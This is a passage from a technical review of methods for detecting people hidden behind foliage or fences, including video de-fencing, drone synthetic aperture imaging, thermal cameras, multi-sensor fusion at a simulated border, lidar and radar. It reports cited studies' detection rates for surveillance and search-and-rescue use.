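The tests with real people are encouraging but few. In a park, CLIP ranked "human figure" first when it had 20 frames of a person walking behind moderate foliage, but not when it had a single frame. A second video shows a person behind denser foliage in a northern forest. In a third, also filmed in a forest, the camera turned while the person walked, and the researchers had to place the window by hand. The person became visible in both forest videos, but judging by eye is a weaker test than running a detector.

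The car behind the garden fence was harder to recover. The researchers combined 30 frames from a hand-held phone. At a shift of 29 pixels per frame the car looked right, but the method selected a different motion with higher contrast. This happens because slats, unlike leaves, are evenly spaced. A shift of one slat spacing puts each slat on top of its neighbor, which produces a sharp picture of the fence. A program given the spacing could reject these motions, but it would also reject a person moving at that rate.

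The method can also fail on an object of medium brightness. In a test with a gray box, black occluders and a white background, it didn't find the box's motion even though only half the box was hidden. The black and white averaged to gray, so the box didn't stand out from the blur. Someone in mid-toned clothes behind dark leaves and against a bright sky might be hard to recover for the same reason.

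A fixed patrol camera records 25 frames in less than a second, so recording time is not the obstacle. But the person has to keep moving, and the method assumes a straight line, a steady speed and a constant distance. It fails if the person stops behind a hedge, and someone crawling at 3 cm per second would need a much longer recording.

### Removing a fence from video

Photographers have the same problem at zoos and tennis courts, and researchers have developed software that removes the fence from their pictures. *Video De-fencing* (Mu, Liu and Yan, 2012) uses parallax both to find the fence and to recover what is behind it. The program first marks pixels that move faster than the scene as probable fence. It then aligns the scene across frames and fills each fence pixel with a refined median of the pixels at that point in other frames.

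A plain median returns the middle value, so it recovers a point only if the fence leaves that point clear in more than half of the frames. A mesh that is 64% open when seen from the front meets this condition, but not when seen from a steep angle.

The program needs a scene without moving objects, a fence much closer to the camera than the scene, and a camera that moves roughly parallel to the fence. With a T-shaped fence, diagonal movement uncovers the whole scene, but purely horizontal or purely vertical movement does not. In an example with a tree as the "fence", one point became visible only after 13 frames, and another never did because the trunk was too thick.

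*My camera can see through fences* (Jonna, Nakka and Sahay, 2018) describes a method that allows the scene to move and uses only three or four frames. A small network, trained to recognize the joints of a fence, found 96% of them in the researchers' own set of 200 pictures and videos. An older method found 26%, but with higher precision (94% compared with 84%). The weak point was again the motion estimate. When the method removed the fence in front of a tennis player, it left errors around the legs and the racket, which moved differently from the rest of the body.

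Even networks built to estimate motion have difficulty doing so through a fence. *Efficient Flow-Guided Multi-frame De-fencing* (2023) reports that standard ones fail on repeated patterns, the same difficulty seen in the car video.

A patrol robot driving along a fence already provides the camera movement that fence removal needs. It is less clear whether fence removal would help the robot's detector, since the software is meant to produce pictures that look good. Where no frame shows a point, the method by Jonna and colleagues fills it in smoothly from its surroundings, which could erase a distant person only a few pixels wide. To find out whether fence removal helps, an operator would have to compare the detector's recall with and without it.

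### Drones that look between the trees

The best results with people come from drones that use *synthetic aperture imaging*, which combines many pictures to imitate a very wide lens. A lens several meters wide, focused on the ground, would blur the branches above it until they almost vanished. To get the same effect, a drone photographs the ground from many positions, and a computer aligns the pictures at ground level and averages them. This is the same averaging as in the ape videos, but the software calculates the shifts from the camera's known positions instead of searching for them.

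In *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020) tested this with a thermal camera above forests near Linz, Austria. Volunteers lay nearly still on the ground while a drone flew back and forth over a 30 by 30 m area at a height of 30 to 35 m. It normally took about 360 pictures in ten minutes. A YOLO detector then searched the combined picture.

| | Combined pictures | Single pictures |
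|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 92.2% | 24.8% |
| Recall | 93% | 50% |
| Precision | 96% | 25% |

In the combined pictures, the detector found 53 of 57 people and raised two false alarms, one on a dog. Three of the four misses were among the 12 people in mixed forest. Some flights covered the same spot on the same day, so these are not 57 independent trials.

The single-picture figures don't measure how many people the drone would have found by pooling the detections from all 360 pictures. Pooling would probably have raised too many false alarms, though. Over one empty conifer forest, the single-picture detector drew 18 false boxes per picture, while the detector for combined pictures drew none.

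This training may also suit anyone who lacks pictures of hidden people, because every person in the training pictures lay in an open meadow. Trees mainly lower the contrast of a combined picture, so after a contrast adjustment a person under trees looks much like a person in the open. Adding simulated occlusion to the single-picture detector's training did not improve its results in early experiments.

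### Fewer pictures and shorter flights

Ten minutes is a long time to spend on a patch the size of a large garden. Kurmi and colleagues calculated how many pictures are needed. In their model, $N$ independent views achieve $1 - 1/N$ of the greatest possible improvement, so 50 views are enough for 98%. A simulation with a laser scan of a real forest reached only 82%, because real branches vary in size and density. Over an actual forest, 25 pictures from an area 14 m across gave nearly the same result as 504 pictures from an area 50 m across.

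*An Autonomous Drone for Search and Rescue in Forests* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021) describes a drone that used this. It flew in straight lines, which required a tenth as many pictures, and did all the computing on board. In 17 field experiments it found 38 of 42 hidden people. With only 42 trials, the 95% range for its true miss rate is about 3% to 23%. According to the journal version, the drone found 30 of 34 people on fixed flight paths, so it must have found all eight in the experiments where it could turn back to check a doubtful spot.

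These people wanted to be found, or at least behaved as if they did. A walker covers 900 m in ten minutes, and even a few steps during the scan would blur the person along with the branches. Several drones that record the scene at the same moment could avoid this. In *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025), four drones followed another drone through dense forest at up to 3 m per second and spread out so that trees never blocked their view of it. The target was known in advance, however, and a patrol first has to detect the intruder.

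### Rebuilding the forest floor from color photographs

Averaging works less well with ordinary color pictures, because a person stands out less from the leaves in color than in a thermal image. In *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (January 2026), Sheffer, Pinchover and colleagues instead build a three-dimensional model of the forest. They train a network to predict the color and density at every point in space, so that pictures computed from the model match the drone's photographs. To remove the trees, they compute a new picture in which each line of sight starts just above the ground.

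An ordinary YOLO detector with a very low threshold marked possible people in the color photographs from the Linz flights, and a second network discarded the boxes that looked like normal forest floor. The average precision was 80.5%, with 34 people found and 18 false alarms. This result counts only people whom the reconstruction had at least partly uncovered, so it may be less close to the thermal result than it seems. The photographs came from eleven flights that contained 55 people according to the earlier study, so the 34 found are about 62% of the people present.

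The method also needs nearly all of the pictures. When the researchers left out a quarter of them, average precision fell to 35% and false alarms rose to 47. The light should be soft, as under clouds or at twilight, because direct sun leaves the ground too dark next to the bright treetops. The researchers excluded the twelfth flight because the software couldn't work out the camera positions, probably for lack of light. Processing took up to 25 minutes on a powerful laptop, in addition to the flight time. That delay may be acceptable in a search for an injured hiker, but an intruder would probably have left by then.

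### What heat shows and hides

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works in the dark and shows a warm person even if their clothes match the background. *WiSARD* (Broyles, Hayner and Leung, 2022) contains about 56,000 drone pictures of people in forests, fields, snow and on coasts in Washington State. A YOLO detector trained on the thermal pictures reached a recall of 96%, compared with 85% for one trained on the color pictures. The two detectors were tested on different pictures, so the comparison is only rough.

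Heat fails as a cue when body and background are equally warm, a condition called *thermal crossover*. It is most common at dawn and dusk, but also happens on rock and sand, which store the sun's heat. On a rocky shore, the thermal detector missed people whom the color detector found with high confidence. Sunlight reflected from treetops can also look as warm as a body. An intruder who knows this could choose a time or place where thermal detection is likely to fail.

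Leaves and wire block heat as well as light, so a thermal camera also sees only what shows through the gaps. Its low resolution may help at a mesh fence. If each pixel blends wire and body, and the wire is as cool as the surroundings, a mesh that hides 36% of a person makes a body 10 degrees warmer than the background look about 6 degrees warmer. The person's outline stays whole, without the many sharp edges that wire adds to a color picture. In the Linz meadow, the volunteers lay under a safety net whose strings were too thin to show up in the combined pictures. This is a reason to try a thermal camera at a fence, but it doesn't prove that one would work, and wire that has been in the sun all day would itself be warm.

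### Several sensors at a simulated border

Using more sensors led to more misses in FOLDOUT, a European research project on detection through foliage, because of how the project combined the sensor data. *Fusion of Heterogenous Sensor Data in Border Surveillance* (Patino, Hubner and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated border with foliage on both sides of a road. Actors crossed it, sometimes trying to hide, while a color camera, a thermal camera and six passive infrared motion sensors watched. The researchers checked each second of 15 recordings against the actors' GPS positions.

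| Sensors | Recall | Precision | Seconds missed | Seconds with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | 17% | 53% | 295 | 54 |
| Color camera | 68% | 11% | 114 | 1,878 |
| Thermal camera | 76% | 20% | 85 | 1,056 |
| Thermal camera and motion sensors | 49% | 40% | 180 | 267 |
| All three | 34% | 55% | 233 | 98 |

The combined system raised an alarm only when the sensors together supplied enough evidence. This removed 91% of the thermal camera's false alarms but increased the number of missed seconds from 85 to 233. If any sensor could raise the alarm alone, recall would be at least 76%, but the guards would get every false alarm from all three sensors.

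The thermal camera's 76% recall is less impressive because its detector also reported somebody in 45% of the seconds when the zone was empty. Alarms raised at random at that rate would have had a recall of 45%. In the three recordings with a single actor, though, the thermal camera detected the person in 22 of 39 seconds, while the color camera did so in only one.

An operator should therefore ask how a product with several sensors decides when to raise an alarm. Requiring the sensors to agree can reduce false alarms, but the system may then miss a person behind foliage who is visible to only one sensor.

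### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures the distance to whatever its laser pulses hit. In principle, it can therefore separate a fence's wire from a person 3 m behind it, whatever their colors, as long as pulses get through the gaps.

In *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (May 2026), Jain and Kothari tested whether lidar could detect objects behind leaves. They put a white foam board behind about 30 cm of vegetation and scanned it from a tripod for nine minutes. They couldn't separate the board from the leaves in the resulting 29 million points, although parts of the board were visible to the eye. A seven-minute scan down through a tree canopy returned too few points from beneath it to detect an object.

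The board was highly reflective and didn't move, so the test was easier than a real search. But it used a single scanner, and the researchers suggest that a closer position or another wavelength might do better. Lidar from aircraft can map the ground under forests because only a few pulses per square meter need to get through, and software can fill in the ground between them. But if 100 pulses fall on each square meter and 5% reach the ground, three or four will hit a person lying there, too few to show a human shape.

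The same study has weaker evidence for the other approaches it tried. Blending color and thermal pictures made people easier to see, but the researchers judged this by eye. They tested synthetic aperture imaging only on computer-generated forest. Their detector reached an mAP of 0.83 on thermal pictures of road traffic, which doesn't show how well it would work in a forest.

Radar can penetrate foliage, though Jain and Kothari consider suitable systems too complex and expensive for most drones. Patino and colleagues add that branches moving in the wind set off false alarms. Long radio waves pass through leaves best, but a wire mesh reflects much of a wave far longer than its openings. A radar with a 75 cm wavelength may therefore work through a hedge but fail at a mesh with 5 cm openings, while a wavelength of about 1 cm may get through the mesh but not the hedge. A buyer should ask for a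 test with the actual barrier.

FOLDOUT also tried lidar on the ground and on a drone, a radar fence, and sensors for sound and ground vibration. The EU's research portal CORDIS lists test sites in Bulgaria, Greece, Finland and French Guiana, but its summary includes no detection rates. The project processed the data from aircraft offline, which is too late for an alarm.

### Moving the camera

Most of these methods try to see through the barrier. It may be easier to find a viewpoint that avoids it. In He's experiment with the soup can, a better viewpoint brought the target back into view.

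A fixed camera could slide sideways on a short rail. If the fence is 20 m away and the person stands 3 m behind it, a slide of about 8 cm uncovers everything hidden by bars 1 cm wide. The lens must show the bars and the gaps separately, because moving the camera reveals little if a single pixel covers both.

A camera mounted high enough can see over the fence. Suppose the fence is 2.4 m high and the person again stands 3 m behind it. A camera 20 m in front of the fence has to be 15 m up to see the person from the knees upward, while a camera 2 m in front needs to be only 3.7 m up. A raised camera looks down at people more steeply, so a detector trained on eye-level pictures may miss them. The operator should therefore repeat the staged walks after moving the camera.
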